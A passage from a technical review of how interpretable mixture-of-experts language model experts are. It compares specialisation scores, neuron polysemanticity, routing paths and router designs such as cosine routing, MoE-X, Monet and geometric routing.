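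The researchers treat higher scores with finer clusters as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. Some increase is automatic, because dividing a cluster into smaller ones can never reduce this kind of score. But the sevenfold rise for the bracket expert is informative, because an expert that promoted the vocabulary of one broad subject should already have had a high score with 10 clusters.

### Clean neurons in a mixed expert

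An expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons. Each neuron could respond to a single concept while the expert as a whole covered hundreds of unrelated ones. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that this is unlikely, because the router sends each expert related tokens.

Lasy and colleagues found that experts were much less unified by subject. For each expert, they identified the 20 sparse-autoencoder latents that best predicted its selection and grouped the latents' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one cluster, and random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The average was 10.8 clusters in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. Each expert's latents were therefore more closely related than chance would produce, but still covered many subjects. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and spices,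 and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

They suggest that such odd combinations might be useful because one expert can store two concepts with little interference if the concepts almost never occur together. Related concepts are more likely to occur in the same token and interfere with each other. A router that makes good use of limited space might therefore group unrelated concepts, and the resulting experts would be harder to name. This is consistent with the finding by Zhuo and colleagues that experts dominate nearly separate sets of latents, because each set can contain many topics.

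There is also preliminary evidence that constant use makes neurons harder to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traces which neurons influenced a model's predictions on 23 short prompts. Neurons in the shared expert, which runs on every token as a dense network does, were largely polysemantic. In many layers, one expert dominated, and its influential neurons had similar themes. The researchers based these observations on reading a handful of examples.

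Sequences of experts may be easier to interpret than single experts. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) recorded the top-ranked expert for each token in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with the same sequence of top-ranked experts often had the same meaning, even in different languages. For example, "overseas" and two Chinese words for it shared a sequence.

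Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, so it is not surprising that tokens on the same path have a lot in common. It would also be impossible to label every path in advance, so paths are probably more useful for finding out what a particular token has in common with others than for listing all of a model's parts.

### Does a better specialisation score mean easier interpretation?

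No published study appears to have compared PES or masking test results with probe or label scores. There is reason to doubt that they would match closely, because both specialisation measures depend on what experts output, while a neuron's meaning depends on how the expert arrives at that output.

An expert might be the only one in its layer to handle C preprocessor directives, spices and electronic components, with an output for each that is at right angles to every other expert's output. It would be highly specialised by both measures but, like the earlier expert for Thai verbs and obituary dates, would have no single theme.

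Three of its neurons do this work, and they could do it in at least two ways.

| Token | Clean neurons | Mixed neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| C preprocessor directive | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ | $v_1$ |
| Spice | $(0, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 1)$ | $v_2$ |
| Electronic component | $(0, 0, 1)$ | $(0, 1, 1)$ | $v_3$ |

In the mixed version, every neuron responds to two unrelated concepts. The expert can still produce the right outputs if its last matrix maps the three neurons to $(v_1 + v_2 - v_3)/2$, $(v_1 - v_2 + v_3)/2$ and $(-v_1 + v_2 + v_3)/2$. For a directive, the first two neurons are active, and their contributions add up to $v_1$.

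Suppose the three concepts are equally common and the neurons don't activate on the expert's many other tokens. A one-neuron probe then has an F1 of 1 in the clean version but only 0.67 in the mixed version, where the best neuron for directives responds just as strongly to spices or to components. Both versions produce identical outputs, so PES and the masking test give them identical results and can't show whether neurons are polysemantic, although the scores could still be correlated across real experts.

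The toy models show a link between routing and features free of superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues examined 1,000 experts from 100 models with ordinary random starting weights. For experts with exactly one feature free of superposition, the router chose the expert for 9.6 per cent of all inputs, but for 67 per cent of inputs in which only that feature was active. However, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition, and the average was 0.7 such features per expert, although each expert had 10 dimensions.

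#### A comparison with judged coherence

The closest evidence from language models is about which tokens each expert receives. *Opening the Black Box* (Ternovtsii, 2025) proposed a router that uses cosine similarity to compare a token's vector with one "anchor" vector per expert. An extra loss pushes the anchors apart. The first version of the paper claimed, based mainly on examples, that this gave experts clearer specialities than an ordinary router does. One expert received "film", "game" and "book", whereas an expert in the ordinary model received "Jordan", "steam" and "tank".

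A revised version of the paper tested this claim properly, using models with 256 experts per layer, and withdrew it. Three language models rated the coherence of each expert's most characteristic tokens from 1 to 10, and were not told which router the expert came from. The cosine router's experts averaged only 0.12 to 0.18 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The revised paper concludes that the training recipe, not the type of router, produces the specialisation.

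Ternovtsii also compared these ratings with two automatic scores for 2,041 experts. The average similarity between the tokens an expert received explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the relationship was slightly negative. An expert's concentration on a small vocabulary explained more, but still at most 12 per cent. Both scores measure routing selectivity, which should be closer to nameability than PES or masking sensitivity is. Since both predict coherence poorly, there is little reason to expect PES or masking sensitivity to predict it well.

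The case studies from *The Expert Strikes Back* fit this result, though three hand-picked experts are weak evidence. The bracket expert had the best label score and received the least distinctive tokens.

*Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) studies reward models, which score how good a response is. It measures how often removing an expert changes the model's preference between two responses, and uses this and the expert's advantage over other experts as indirect measures of interpretability, without testing whether they track it. Using them makes sense for checking whether the examples used to describe an expert are representative, but an expert can change many preferences for reasons that are hard to describe.

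Researchers could test the link directly by adding label scores to the within-layer comparison of output similarity and masking proposed earlier. OLMoE would suit this because every expert in eight of its layers already has labels. The stricter label test would avoid judging experts only by their strongest examples.

### Designs meant to be interpretable

Ternovtsii withdrew the claim of better specialisation but kept the claim that cosine routing is easier to inspect. One can explain each choice by pointing to the anchor closest to the token. This advantage seems small because an ordinary router also takes a dot product between the token and a vector for each expert. Its ranking therefore depends on the same cosines, multiplied by the lengths of the experts' vectors.

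Knowing which anchor was closest also doesn't explain what the anchor means. In the revised paper's example sentence, the router sent "film" to an expert for films, which is easy to understand. But it sent "1995" to one expert whose top tokens were "Tri", "cost" and "red", and to another whose top tokens included "national".

Other designs change the experts themselves. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduces MoE-X, which is designed to have few active neurons per token. Its experts use ReLU, so many of their neurons output exactly zero, and its router favours the experts that would have the fewest active neurons. Counting those neurons would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number from statistics of the experts' weights. Fewer active neurons leave less to explain for each token, but a neuron that is seldom active could still respond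 to several rare concepts.

Monet, a 2025 design by Park and colleagues, greatly increases the number of experts. The aim is to give each expert so narrow a role that it can be interpreted on its own. Researchers can then change what the model can do by switching experts on or off. Lasy and colleagues cite Monet as evidence that routing becomes more monosemantic when there are many more experts. This fits their own explanation that experts mix concepts because there are far more concepts than experts.

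*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses experts that can each write in only one direction, and calls them "monosemantic by construction". An expert's effect is easy to describe because it always pushes the residual stream along the same line. However, the router could still select the expert for two unrelated kinds of token, so the design does not guarantee that it runs for only one reason.
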